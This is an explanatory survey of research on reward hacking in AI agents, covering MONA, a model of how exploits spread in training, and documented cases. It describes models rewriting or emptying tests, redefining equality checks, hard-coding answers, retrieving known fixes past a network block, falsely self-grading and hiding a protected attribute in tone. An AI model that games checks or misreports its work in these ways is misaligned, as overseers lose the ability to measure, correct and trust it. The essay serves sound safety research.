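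In the third environment, Camera Dropbox, an agent pushes a box into a hole on a small grid. A camera ends the attempt when it detects a box going in, but an agent that blocks the camera can push in a second box and collect a second reward. In the results that Farquhar and colleagues released for a small neural network, the agent used this exploit in 91.5% of attempts after ordinary training and behaved as intended in 7.7%. After training with MONA, it used the exploit in none and behaved as intended in 99.9%.

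### The cost of MONA and the limits of approval

MONA gives up good strategies along with bad ones if the overseer can't see their value. Farquhar and colleagues mention a famous move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, that experts thought was a mistake but that turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it. In theory, MONA loses nothing if approval perfectly reflects an action's long-term value, and it does at least as well as an expert if approval reflects how well that expert would do after the action. Real overseers are less accurate. When Farquhar and colleagues added noise to the approval in Camera Dropbox, the agent needed a longer optimisation horizon to perform well, and longer horizons made it more likely to block the camera. They did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, whose exploits they thought developers could still detect and fix.

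Under MONA, the test result in the 300-step bug repair could reward only the last step, and an overseer would have to judge the other 299 without seeing how the attempt ended. MONA also doesn't prevent exploits that fit within one step. An agent that writes code in a single step can still hard-code the expected outputs, so each step has to be small enough for the overseer to evaluate properly.

The overseer also has to judge the action before seeing its results. In the earlier example, suppose the overseer lets the agent finish the code and bases its approval on the score. The trivial tests then get 0.95 and the thorough ones 0.5. Training favours trivial tests again, even though it still optimises one step at a time, because the approval now includes the later reward.

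In the loan environment, Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen model complete each attempt and used its result as approval for the rewritten application. The agent learned to encode the nationality in the tone of its summary, and the frozen model responded to the tone. Even relying on a prediction can lead an overseer to approve such an exploit if the overseer doesn't understand the reasons behind the prediction. For example, traders in a prediction market might spot the hidden nationality and correctly forecast a high score, and an overseer who relied on the market would unknowingly approve the exploit. At the extreme, an overseer who plays out every attempt and reports the final reward has recreated ordinary reinforcement learning.

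Developers would probably have to train a model to give approval at scale. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tried this with simple classifiers that predicted whether a move belonged to intended behaviour or to the exploit. The best run had no exploits, but the agent behaved as intended in only 11.9% of attempts. Most of these pilot experiments used a single random seed, and none ran for more than 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original work. An agent that rarely completes the task also has little opportunity to block a camera, so the absence of exploits does not yet show that learned approval is safe.

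## How training turns a rare exploit into a habit

When one final test result determines the reward for all three hundred steps of an attempt, an exploit can start to spread after a single success. If the tests pass, the training update makes everything in that attempt more likely, including the exploit. The agent then uses the exploit more often, earns more reward from it, and makes fewer honest attempts. How quickly this happens depends mainly on how much more reward the exploit earns than honest work, so exploits spread fastest on tasks the agent can rarely complete honestly.

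### How an agent first tries an exploit

Training can reinforce only what the agent does. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a small model on mathematics problems, with other language models checking its answers. Some checkers accepted empty answers, such as a lone opening brace or the words "Thought process:". But the untrained model gave such answers in only 19 of 174,760 attempts. When Lyu and colleagues trained it without further preparation, it did not learn to exploit the checker within 300 updates.

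They then added 14 kinds of empty answer to the model's fine-tuning examples, at different frequencies, before training it against the checkers. To predict which kind the model would exploit first, they multiplied how often the model produced it by how often the checker accepted it. The model learned to exploit the checker in 12 of the main runs, and the kind with the highest product came first in all 12, while the kind that the checker accepted most often came first in only 6. By the same calculation, if the bug-fixing agent tries an exploit in 2% of attempts and it works 90% of the time, the agent earns 18 rewards per thousand attempts. An exploit that always works but that the agent tries in only 0.1% of attempts earns it one reward per thousand.

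A model that reasons before acting can find exploits deliberately. In March 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI published passages of reasoning that the company's models had written during training. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reproduces some of them. In one passage, the model plans to make a verification function always return true. In another, after repeated timeouts, it observes that the tests only call the main function and check what it returns, so it decides to report success immediately whenever the input is empty. In a third, it considers reading a variable inside the test as "the only option".

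These are selected passages, so they don't show how often the models cheated or how quickly the exploits spread. They show models working out exploits from how the tests operate, and in two of the three, the model seems to have run out of legitimate approaches first. An agent may therefore try exploits more often on hard tasks, even before training has rewarded any.

### A model with two strategies

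Suppose that, on one kind of bug, the agent either attempts an honest repair or uses a single exploit. It uses the exploit in 2% of attempts, and the exploit passes the tests 90% of the time. In a simplified policy gradient, each update multiplies the probability of a strategy by exp(η × its average reward), then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. The odds of exploit to honest attempt after t updates are

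odds(t) = odds(0) × exp(η × (r_E − r_H) × t)

where r_E and r_H are the average rewards of the exploit and of honest work. Subtracting the same baseline from both rewards changes nothing, because only the gap matters. The starting odds are 0.02/0.98, or 1 to 49, so the two strategies become equally common after

t = log 49 / (η × gap) = 3.89 / (η × gap)

If honest work succeeds 5% of the time, the gap is 0.85 and parity comes after about 4.6/η updates. Exploits already have a large share of the reward at the start, because 1.8% of all attempts pass through the exploit and 4.9% pass honestly. That makes 27% of rewarded attempts exploits. With η = 0.1, training proceeds as follows:

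| Update | Attempts that use the exploit | Attempts that pass | Passes that are exploits | Attempts that really fix the bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 7% | 27% | 4.9% |
| 20 | 10% | 14% | 67% | 4.5% |
| 40 | 38% | 37% | 92% | 3.1% |
| 60 | 77% | 70% | 98% | 1.2% |
| 80 | 95% | 86% | 99.7% | 0.3% |

For the first 20 updates, the agent still makes a genuine attempt at the repair nine times in ten. By update 60, it uses the exploit in more than three quarters of its attempts. The pass rate rises throughout, while real repairs almost disappear.

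If honest work succeeds 85% of the time, the gap is 0.05 and parity takes about 78/η updates, 17 times as long. With η = 0.1, the exploit grows from 2% to only 3.3% of attempts after 100 updates.

Making the exploit rarer before training delays parity only modestly, because the number of updates needed depends on the logarithm of the starting odds. If the agent starts with exploits in 0.2% of attempts instead of 2%, it reaches parity on the hard bug after 7.3/η updates instead of 4.6/η.

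In this example honest skill never improves, so real repairs can only decline. In practice, an agent may improve at both honest work and exploits. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, worked out when this makes reward rise but correctness fall, assuming the checker never rejects a correct answer. The share of attempts that are correct equals the pass rate times the honest share of passes, so correctness falls when the honest share shrinks by a larger factor than the pass rate grows. For example, if the pass rate rises from 40% to 60% while exploits rise from 10% to 50% of passes, real repairs fall from 36% to 30% of attempts.

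### Evidence that hard tasks breed exploits

Lyu and colleagues tested the effect of difficulty by comparing hard problems, which the model had initially solved once or twice in eight attempts, with easy ones, which it had solved five to seven times. Among the runs with planted exploits, exploitation took hold in 12 of 21 on hard problems and in none of the 12 on easy ones.

Their training method, GRPO, increases the effect because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which gives rare rewards more weight. An accepted exploit received an advantage about 2.6 times as large on hard problems as on easy ones. In the two-strategy example, this division would initially make the exploit's lead about 24 times as large on the hard bug as on the easy one, instead of 17 times. However, the experiment used one small model and planted exploits, and its hard and easy problems came from partly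 different sources.

Task order can matter for the same reason. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 training runs in which small models wrote programs for coding puzzles. One loophole let the model write the function that tested its solution. Developers often train on easy tasks first, but in these experiments exploits reached half of all attempts sooner with that order than with many others. Deng and colleagues suggest this happens because the order concentrates hard tasks late in training, when honest successes are too rare to compete with exploits the model has already discovered.

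How hard a task is depends on the agent's current skill, so the exploit may not take over if honest skill improves quickly enough. If honest success on the bug rises steadily from 5% to 95% during training, the exploit's advantage shrinks and finally reverses. In the two-strategy model, the exploit never reaches half of attempts if this improvement takes fewer than about 9.7/η updates, or 97 with η = 0.1. But this calculation assumes that honest skill improves on a fixed schedule. As the exploit becomes more common, the agent has fewer honest successes to learn from, which slows the improvement.

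### What the model leaves out

An ordinary policy gradient learns a strategy's value by trying it, so a rare exploit starts more slowly than in the simplified model. If the policy has one adjustable score for each strategy, the logarithm of the odds grows by

2η × x(1 − x) × gap

per update, where x is the exploit's current share of attempts. At x = 0.02, that is about one twenty-fifth of the simplified rate. Parity on the hard bug takes about 33/η updates instead of 4.6/η, although the easy bug still takes 17 times as long as the hard one.

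Luck also affects when an exploit takes over. If 2% of attempts contain an exploit, 85% of groups of eight attempts contain none. Larger groups make an early discovery more likely, and Deng and colleagues found that more attempts per task can make the takeover happen sooner. They also found that runs with identical settings reached the takeover at different times, and that a model that exploited more often at the start did not always reach it first.

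A deeper problem is that the result depends on what counts as a strategy. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) applies the same multiplicative rule to individual answers instead of strategies. Two answers that earn the same reward then keep the same odds relative to each other throughout training, as they do under the drift penalty. On the hard bug, exploits would remain 27% of passes, and training would only eliminate the failures.

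The two versions differ because the strategy version assumes that an agent can choose to attempt an honest repair but not whether it succeeds. That assumption seems more accurate when the agent keeps meeting new bugs, since each needs a different repair, while the same command can disable the tests every time. If the agent keeps practising on the same few bugs, it can memorise the repairs that passed, and the version for individual answers may fit better.

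Real models also share their weights across tasks, so a reward on one task changes behaviour on others. Li and colleagues studied this with a tiny model and 64 single-digit multiplication problems. The checker accepted the right answer and one wrong answer for each problem, and the researchers varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer. Before training, wrong answers made up about 13% of rewarded answers. Training reduced this share to 2.5% when the accepted wrong answer was different for every problem. When it was the same for all 64, the share after training averaged 16%, ranging from 2% to 56% across runs. Larger updates raised it much further.

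Whether a wrong answer becomes a habit depends on how many tasks accept it, because each task that accepts it makes the agent more likely to give it on other tasks, and each task that rejects it makes the agent less likely to. In a control where learning on one problem could not affect another, the number of problems that accepted the same wrong answer made almost no difference. This suggests that the bug-fixing agent would carry the trick of disabling a widely used test program from project to project, but that training on other projects would discourage a trick that works on only one.

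Deng and colleagues saw a related pattern in a second coding environment, where the prompt included example tests that were enough to earn the reward. Many early exploits were wrong programs that happened to pass the examples. Programs that hard-coded the examples' answers were much rarer at first but eventually dominated. For one grid-colouring puzzle, the model's program returned fixed answers for three grid sizes and 0 for all others. Hard-coding works on any task that displays its tests, which probably explains why it spread further than lucky mistakes. Moya and colleagues identify another source of acceleration that the constant growth rate misses. As exploits become a larger share of rewarded attempts, they contribute more to each update, which can favour them further.

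### From one cheat in eighty to nearly every attempt

Developers can introduce an exploit themselves when they prepare a model for reinforcement learning. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) asked models to solve a puzzle by combining given numbers to reach a target. The model could edit both the file for its solution and the file containing the test. The reward depended on whether the test passed. A separate check, which did not affect the reward, established whether the arithmetic was right.

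Khalifa and colleagues first trained eight models directly on this reward. Only two learned to cheat, and the other six got better at the puzzle. The team then fine-tuned models on about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini. They had kept only solutions that passed the test, which is common practice, but about 1.2% of these were cheats that o4-mini had written when it couldn't find an answer.

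After this fine-tuning, the models still almost never cheated. Reinforcement learning then raised the cheating rate for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B to between 80% and 90% at its peak, and to over 96% in their final evaluation. Cheating replaced genuine solutions, which became rarer as it spread. When the team raised the proportion of cheats in a fixed set of 2,000 examples, the models started cheating earlier.

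The examples also influenced which exploit the model learned. The fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct almost always rewrote the test to return true. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had discovered cheating without any examples, changed the target number to match a sum it could do. But Llama 3.1-8B hardly ever cheated, even after seeing the same examples, and some smaller models' cheating rates stayed below 20%. The two-strategy model doesn't explain these differences, which may come from the language models' earlier training.

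Exploits can also arise without such examples. A team at IBM Research and the Notre Dame–IBM Technology Ethics Lab built four training environments with deliberate loopholes, which IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes:

- **Compliance that depends on context:** harmful and harmless requests came in different writing styles. Models learned to behave safely only when the style resembled a test.
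- **Self-grading:** models answered questions and reported whether their answers were correct. When audits were rare, they claimed to be correct regardless.
- **A proxy for quality:** the reward for a summary measured how many word sequences it shared with a reference text. Models produced summaries that scored well but were less useful or coherent.
- **Tampering:** models submitted code inside a data record that also contained a score, and some changed the score instead of solving the task.

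Exploits appeared in almost every case, although nobody instructed the models to cheat. In the first two environments, models found the exploit by chance, were rewarded for it and then used it more and more. In the summary task, the reward favoured word overlap from the beginning, so models did not need to discover an exploit by chance. Exploits often grew alongside real improvements, which made them harder to notice. Models that had learned one exploit could also transfer it to new tasks or find other exploits faster.

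IBM Research distinguishes this from ordinary reward hacking, arguing that it can happen even when the reward is correctly specified. That distinction is doubtful for at least three of the environments, because a reward that an agent can win with a false claim, a useless summary or an edited score is misspecified. Since the loopholes were deliberate, the experiments show how readily exploits grow once they are available, but they don't show how common such loopholes are in commercial training.

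### Blocked exploits and new routes at Qwen

Qwen3-Coder-Next, an open model from the Qwen team, developed exploits during training on real software projects. *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes tasks built from bugs that programmers had already fixed in public, so the agent's copy of a project might include later changes that contained the answer. The team removed these changes and the links to the online original, as is standard.

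Later in training, the agent found other routes. It tried to reconnect its copy to the code-hosting site GitHub, download the project again, or fetch its history with general-purpose download commands. Cutting off the internet would have stopped this, but the agent needed it to install software and read documentation.

The team instead blocked any command that contained both a link to a code repository and a word associated with network access, such as "git" or "curl". The agent received a message explaining what it was not allowed to do. After improving this rule, the team inspected attempts by hand and reported that the exploits had effectively disappeared.

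The report plots scores on SWE-bench Verified against training steps, with and without the blocker. As the agent trained without the blocker became more capable, it learned to retrieve known answers through various git commands. Its score counts those answers too, so it doesn't measure repair skill alone. In the run with the blocker, the average attempt grew from 50 to 130 turns during training, which the team interprets as an emerging ability to work on long tasks.

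Blocking one exploit leaves the reward gap on hard tasks in place, so another can grow instead. When Lyu and colleagues repeated two runs with the leading exploit forbidden, a different exploit took hold each time, only 10 updates later than the original in one run and 20 in the other.

The Qwen-Turbo pass rates from *The Verification Horizon* suggest which shortcuts training would favour. Attempts that retrieved the actual repair passed about 13 percentage points more often than the rest. If retrieval caused the whole difference, the two-strategy model would predict that it grows from 4.3% of attempts to half in about 24/η updates. The same calculation would predict that altering the test configuration becomes rarer, because its pass rate was below average. But on bugs that the agent would otherwise fail to fix, even a trick that seldom works can earn more reward than honest work, and training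 would then make it more common.

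## Measured effects of training, task length and difficulty

Under the growth model, reinforcement learning spreads exploits, so models should game their tasks more after such training than before it, and most of all on tasks they can rarely complete honestly. Researchers have looked for both effects, usually by testing finished models whose training they did not control. Most comparisons show more gaming after training and on harder tasks. The effect of task length is much harder to isolate because other things also change when a task gets longer.

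### Models before and after reinforcement learning

In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built eight settings in which a model can score well by doing something its user would not want. A customer-service agent can protect its rating by withholding the feedback link from angry customers. A sales agent can reach its quota only by recording an invalid sale. A data-entry agent finds one of its task files empty and can invent an answer that the scoring script will accept. In two others, the model writes programs for puzzles in which one of the tests expects a wrong output.

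They ran four pairs of open models through these settings. In each pair, the developer had made the second model by training the first to reason, using reinforcement learning on checkable problems that included mathematics and code. The second model gamed its tasks more often in all four pairs, by 32% to 170%. The increase averaged 301% in the three coding settings and 43% in the other five. These increases are relative, so a rise from 2% to 8% and a rise from 20% to 80% would both count as 300%.

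If models had learned exploits from code graded by tests, we would expect a larger effect on coding, as was found. But the models in each pair also differed in other ways. Some developers had used reward models on a broader set of tasks. The pair with the 32% increase also differed in preference training, and its first model had already learned to imitate the reasoning of two models trained with reinforcement learning, which probably reduced the measured difference. The earlier models also struggled in complicated settings such as data entry and sometimes could not have carried out the exploit, so some of the measured increase is an increase in skill. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues had no access to the commercial models' training runs and could not tell whether training had rewarded exploits or had only taught a style of reasoning that tends to find them.

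*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested agents on longer command-line tasks, which involve building data pipelines, searching logs, speeding up code and reconstructing damaged records. Each task has an honest solution, but the agent can often access files that reveal answers or scoring rules, as in many public benchmarks. Thaman logged every command and used fixed rules to flag exploits. A manual check of 50 flagged runs agreed with the rules in 47. In one flagged run, the agent had to train a classifier and report its accuracy. It read the checking script, noticed that it never opened the classifier file, and submitted an empty classifier file and made-up scores.

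DeepSeek-V3 used exploits in 0.6% of cases (95% confidence interval 0.1% to 2.6%) and DeepSeek-R1-Zero in 13.9% (10.0% to 18.5%), and the gap appeared in all four kinds of work. The two models share an architecture and initial training on text. V3 then learned mainly from example answers, while R1-Zero went straight to reinforcement learning. Thaman did not test the base model they share, so reinforcement learning may have introduced the behavior, or V3's example answers may have suppressed behavior that was already there. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 were also trained partly with reinforcement learning, and neither used an exploit on the standard tasks, so reinforcement learning doesn't always produce a high rate.

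A similar split appears on logic puzzles. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) asked models to find a general rule, such as "trains carrying red cars go east", but used a checker that tested only whether the answer classified the given examples correctly. Models trained on verifiable rewards, including GPT-5 and Olmo 3, sometimes listed each example's label instead of stating a rule. GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Ministral, which lack that training, did not. This comparison is even less controlled than the paired ones because it uses different models from different developers.

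### Experiments that control the training

Moya and colleagues provide stronger causal evidence because they did the training themselves. They ran GRPO against a faulty checker, starting from a model that already gave many wrong answers the checker accepted. Each run used only 320 sampled responses. The share of test answers that the checker accepted rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share that was correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. The changes were in the same direction in all five repetitions.

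Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, found a less extreme version without planting any exploit. They trained small models on requests with constraints that a program can check, such as including exactly five numbers. The checker did not test whether the reply answered the request. Across five model configurations, the average constraint score rose from 27.0 to 44.9 out of 100, but the quality of the answers, as rated by GPT-5.6 Sol, fell from 4.5 to 3.0 out of 10. Yoon and colleagues then repeated the training with a reward that also depended on how plausible the reply was as an answer to the request without the constraints. Quality was 4.6, and the constraint score still rose to 34.6. The other settings were the same, so the narrow reward caused the decline in quality.

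Large commercial models have the same weakness. When DeepSeek V4 Pro was asked for an explanation, three judge models rated its answer 9.33 out of 10. When the five-number constraint was added, it replied only "No. 0 1 2 3 4", which fully met the constraint but was rated 2.00.

The best evidence on the other side comes from an experiment in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026). Zhang registered the design and main predictions in advance, then trained two versions of the same small model on 250 short Python exercises. One version was rewarded for passing the original tests, about three per exercise, and the other for passing a much stricter set of about 105. After 400 training steps, the two versions differed by only 0.2 percentage points on new exercises, across five runs of each.

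The weak tests rewarded some wrong programs. Of the 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the stricter tests, about half contained real bugs. The rest failed because of quirks in the stricter tests or could not be classified. But such programs did not become more common during training, and the untrained model had already produced the same wrong outputs. Two other small models gave similar results.

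Zhang's result can be reconciled with Moya and colleagues' by looking at the mistakes. Zhang's models wrote what look like genuine but buggy attempts, and in the largest group all 55 wrong programs were different. A bug that happens to pass on one exercise doesn't help on the next, and the multiplication experiment by Li and colleagues would also lead us to expect little growth in that case. Zhang limits the claim to short exercises and models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and long agentic tasks offer many more reusable tricks.

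### Longer tasks

An agent has more chances to use an exploit on a long task, even if it behaves the same way at each step as on a short one. If it uses an exploit in 1% of single tasks, it will use at least one exploit in 6.8% of seven-task chains (1 − 0.99⁷). A higher rate on longer tasks therefore doesn't by itself show that long tasks make an agent more inclined to cheat.

Thaman joined between one and seven tasks into chains, with each task depending on the output of the previous one. The exploit rate was low for chains of one or two tasks, rose moderately up to four, jumped at five and then levelled off. A constant chance of an exploit on each task would have produced a smooth rise, so it doesn't explain the jump. The fifth task is also the first that the agent cannot check for itself, because the grader uses hidden data. Thaman plausibly attributes the jump to that loss of feedback,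 but chain length and hidden checks changed together, so their effects can't be separated. The sample is also small. Each model attempted five chains of each length, so the average exploit rate of 8.1% at length five amounts to about five chains across all 13 models.

Length can also matter because an agent remembers what it has found. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) placed text games in a mock file system with planted exploits, such as a hidden file containing the answer, and automatically recorded any use of them. When three models played ten games of the word puzzle Wordle in a row with full memory, they often played several games before first opening the answer file, but almost always opened it again after that. Reusing the file takes no effort once a model has found it, which would explain the behaviour more simply than Roth and colleagues' description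 of it as "addictive".

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on much larger jobs. Agents had to write 30 complete systems from specifications, ranging from a data-format parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. They could run visible tests that each covered one feature, while hidden tests combined the same features in realistic ways without adding requirements. The study measured reward hacking as the visible pass rate minus the hidden pass rate. The 90th-percentile gap across runs grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference solution. The largest gap was 21 points for reference solutions under 10,000 lines and 100 points for those over 25,000.

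Much of that gap comes from incomplete work, which Zhao and colleagues found was far more common than deliberate exploits. In one database project, the agent wrote separate code for joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups. It passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones, because the pieces could not work together. This is still a failure of the tests as a reward, since they would give full credit to a database that doesn't work. But such failures show that large systems are hard to build correctly, not necessarily that agents cheat more on them. Code length also explains only about a fifth of the variation in the gap (R² = 0.21).

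Giving an agent more time on the same task is a cleaner test of length. Zhao and colleagues let agents revise their programs over many rounds. The gap between visible and hidden test scores did not reliably close, and the largest gaps often widened. In one run, an agent asked to write a C compiler first produced a real one of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. It later wrote a 2,900-line table that matched the visible test programs to stored answers. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones, and the program managing the search kept it because it scored higher. No training took place, but selecting for the visible score favoured the exploit in the same way that training can.

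When Zhao and colleagues made the visible tests more thorough by adding ones that combined features, the gap shrank from 35 points to 9 on the database task but grew by 25 points on the C compiler. The agent learned useful information about the database from the extra tests, but on the compiler it struggled to satisfy all of them at once.

The longest tasks are in *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which has 20 projects that would each take a skilled person an estimated 40 to 400 hours. Thirteen combinations of models and agent software attempted each project five times, for a total of 1,300 runs averaging 27.2 million tokens. A language model read every run and scored how suspicious it was. The agent took at least one step towards an exploit in 13.8% of runs. It submitted an exploit in 132 runs (10.2%), none of which earned any reward.

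Some of these attempts needed 30 to 40 steps or more. In one, Gemini 3.1 Pro had to rewrite Kubernetes, a large system for managing servers, in another programming language. After about 25 steps it judged the job infeasible. The checker would restore the original tests before running them, so the model wrote a build script that would run after the restoration, empty the tests and insert 3,005 dummy ones, enough to meet the project's minimum of 3,000 passing tests. Checks on the integrity of the tests and build tools caught the tampering.

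Exploit attempts, even elaborate ones, used between 0.05 and 0.45 times as many tokens as honest runs on the same task, so an agent could try between two and twenty exploits with the tokens needed for one honest attempt. In training, that would give it many more opportunities to find one that works. The exploits that Desai and colleagues' checks caught would earn no reward, though, so training on these projects would not reinforce them. The study has no matching set of short tasks, so it shows that agents attempt exploits on very long tasks but not that length makes them do so more often.

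### Harder tasks

The evidence on difficulty is clearer because Thaman changed the difficulty of the honest work while leaving the available exploits as they were. The hard version of each task has between two and ten times as much data, along with misleading files, tighter limits and additional hidden checks. Honest solutions took a median of 23 tool calls, up from 12. The exploit rate rose for all 13 models, including these five:

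| Model | Standard tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

The increases for models that started near zero are too small to be reliable individually, but increases in all 13 models are very unlikely to be due to chance. A model's clean record on easy tasks is therefore weak evidence about its behavior on harder ones. Agents also faced more time pressure in the hard versions and could see less of the grading, so the extra work may not explain the whole increase.

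Roth and colleagues varied difficulty by allowing fewer guesses in Wordle or shuffling a sliding puzzle more thoroughly. Across three games, the five models generally used planted exploits more often as difficulty rose, though each combination of model, game and difficulty level had only ten runs.

Thaman also made the exploits harder without changing the honest work, by locking the scoring files, restricting access to other files, randomising intermediate outputs and verifying each step. The average exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the success rate barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. The agents evidently did not need the exploits to succeed at these tasks. Thaman expects these measures to help less as models get better at finding subtle exploits.

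In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) studied the extreme case of difficulty, where honest success is impossible. They altered the tests of existing programming tasks to contradict the written instructions, for instance by requiring a prime-checking function to classify 7 as not prime. They told agents to follow the instructions, and to stop and explain if the tests were wrong, so any pass is an exploit. One version of each task changes a single expected answer. Another adds a test that conflicts with an existing one, so no ordinary program can pass both.

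On tasks from real software projects, GPT-5 passed 76% of the first version and 54% of the second. On short programming puzzles with a single changed answer, it passed only 2.9%. Some of its solutions to the software project tasks were ingenious. When a test required one value to equal two different strings, GPT-5 created a value that compares as equal to any string.

These rates depend heavily on the instructions. On the puzzles with conflicting tests, GPT-5's rate was 92% under loose instructions and 1% under the strictest ones. On the software projects, strict wording made less difference, but giving GPT-5 a command it could use to hand the task to a person cut its rate on conflicting tests from 54% to 9%. This suggests that much of the gaming happened because the agent had no other acceptable way to finish. An agent is in the same position during training if admitting failure earns a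 completion reward of 0 (see the section on credit assignment).

A result from Zhong and colleagues appears to conflict with Thaman's. They expected more cheating on complex tasks, but models cheated more often on the impossible version of a task when the original was easier. The results probably differ because the two studies varied different things. In the growth model, an exploit spreads according to how much more reward it earns than honest work. Thaman made honest work harder and kept the exploits the same, which widens that difference. In the impossible tasks, honest work always earns 0, so the original difficulty affects only how hard it is to cheat. Zhong and colleagues point out that an agent may need to understand a complicated project before it can find a shortcut. Difficulty therefore favours exploits only when it hinders honest work more than it hinders cheating.

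### Whether stronger models game more

Zhong and colleagues found that more capable models generally cheated more, whereas Zhao and colleagues found that more capable models had smaller gaps. The two measures could disagree even if every model were equally willing to cheat. Suppose that two agents both try an exploit on 40% of impossible tasks, and that they differ only in skill (the figures are invented):

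| | Weaker agent | Stronger agent |
|---|---|---|
| Visible tests passed on a large project | 95% | 98% |
| Hidden tests passed | 50% | 85% |
| **Gap, as in SpecBench** | **45 points** | **13 points** |
| Impossible tasks on which it tries an exploit | 40% | 40% |
| Exploits that work | 20% | 80% |
| **Impossible tasks passed, as in ImpossibleBench** | **8%** | **32%** |

The stronger agent looks better on SpecBench, which mostly detects unfinished work, because it builds systems that work. It looks worse on ImpossibleBench because the tasks there can be passed only by cheating, and the benchmark counts only cheating that succeeds, which is more likely with a more skilled agent.

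Real models also differ in more than skill. In Thaman's tests, Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 had similar success rates (88.5% and 87.9%), but o3 used exploits in 11.8% of cases and Claude Opus 4.5 in none. Desai and colleagues found a similar spread on their very long projects, where GPT-5.5 submitted exploits in 26% of runs and Claude Opus 4.8 in 1%. Zhong and colleagues also report that Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older and weaker Sonnet 3.7. Differences in how developers train their models seem to matter at least as much as capability, although none of these studies can show which part of the training is responsible.

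Varying a single model's reasoning effort avoids some of this confusion. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested six models with both a small and a large budget for reasoning before acting. All six gamed their tasks more with the large budget, but for three of them the difference was within the margin of error, and every model had at least one setting where more reasoning led to less gaming. The two Claude models gamed their tasks as much or more with no reasoning at all. More reasoning may help a model find an exploit or reconsider using one.

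A rate measured in one situation is also weak evidence of how a model behaves in others. In Roth and colleagues' games, Claude Sonnet 4.6 opened the hidden answer file in 1.8% of runs but exploited a planted bug in 36%.

### The missing comparison

No study described here isolates the effect of horizon length. To do so, an experiment would need to keep the task's goal, checker and exploit the same and change only the number of steps the agent must take before it earns the reward. Thaman's chains introduce hidden checks partway through, the projects in *SpecBench* grow in complexity as well as size, and *SWE-Marathon* includes only long projects.

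Gaming is also harder to measure on longer tasks. Zhong and colleagues asked two Claude models to spot cheating in transcripts where every pass was known to be an exploit. The models caught 86% to 89% of cases on the short puzzles but only 42% to 65% on the larger software projects, where an agent might, for example, justify an exploit as preserving compatibility with older code. Desai and colleagues also used a language model to read their very long runs, and they treat their rates as lower bounds. An exploit missed by both the checker and the language model would be counted as an honest success.

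The most important gap is that none of these experiments trains one copy of a model on a learned preference reward and another on a task-completion reward, using the same tasks and amount of compute, and compares their behavior. It is therefore unclear whether a rise in gaming after training on checkable tasks comes from the kind of reward or from more reinforcement learning of any kind.

Yoon and colleagues examined three pairs of models from the Olmo 3 family, each with one version saved after preference training and another after further reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. In all three pairs, the later version met more constraints but answered the requests less well. Because the second stage built on the first, the pairs show what completion rewards did to a model that already had preference training. They do not show what the same effort on more preference training would have done.

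A fair experiment would need a measure of success that neither reward uses, such as expert review of the finished work. The preference-trained copy would probably fail by writing persuasive reports of poor repairs, and the other by special-casing tests, so a benchmark that detects only test tampering would make the preference-trained copy appear honest. The experiment would also need to compare the copies at several points in training, because the two kinds of reward tend to go wrong at different speeds.

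## Documented cases, from rewritten tests to a coordinated attack

Most controlled experiments on specification gaming use loopholes that researchers planted or tasks they altered. In four well-documented cases from 2025 and 2026, the evaluators only wanted to measure what a model could do, and the model gamed the test. The models received no training reward for their scores, so these cases can't show training reinforcing an exploit. They show how trained models behaved when a program scored their work.

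### o3 and the scoring code

METR's tests of OpenAI's o3, published in June 2025, used two sets of programming and AI-research tasks called HCAST and RE-Bench. In a graphics-processor task, o3 copied the grader's answer and disabled a function that the timing depended on, so its code appeared to run almost infinitely fast.

In another run, o3 redefined "equal" so that the scoring program counted any output as equal to the correct answer. The code could then skip the calculation and still pass.

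METR found cheating in 0.7% of an early o3 version's HCAST runs. Cheating was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, or 30% of runs or more, and on one RE-Bench task o3 eventually cheated in every run. The most obvious difference is that o3 could read the entire scoring program on RE-Bench. METR suggests this made the program easier to bypass and may have prompted the model to try. But the RE-Bench tasks may also be harder, and METR ran the two sets of tasks with different agent software.

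METR also used different methods to look for cheating on the two sets of tasks. On RE-Bench, it inspected unusually high scores by hand and then read every run in the three groups of tasks where it had found cheating. HCAST scores have a ceiling, so a score gained by cheating doesn't stand out, and METR relied on another model to flag suspicious runs. When METR tried both methods on an older model's RE-Bench runs, they found five cases in total. Inspecting high scores found three, and the monitoring model found four. The true rates are therefore probably higher than the reported ones, and the gap between the two sets of tasks is only approximate.

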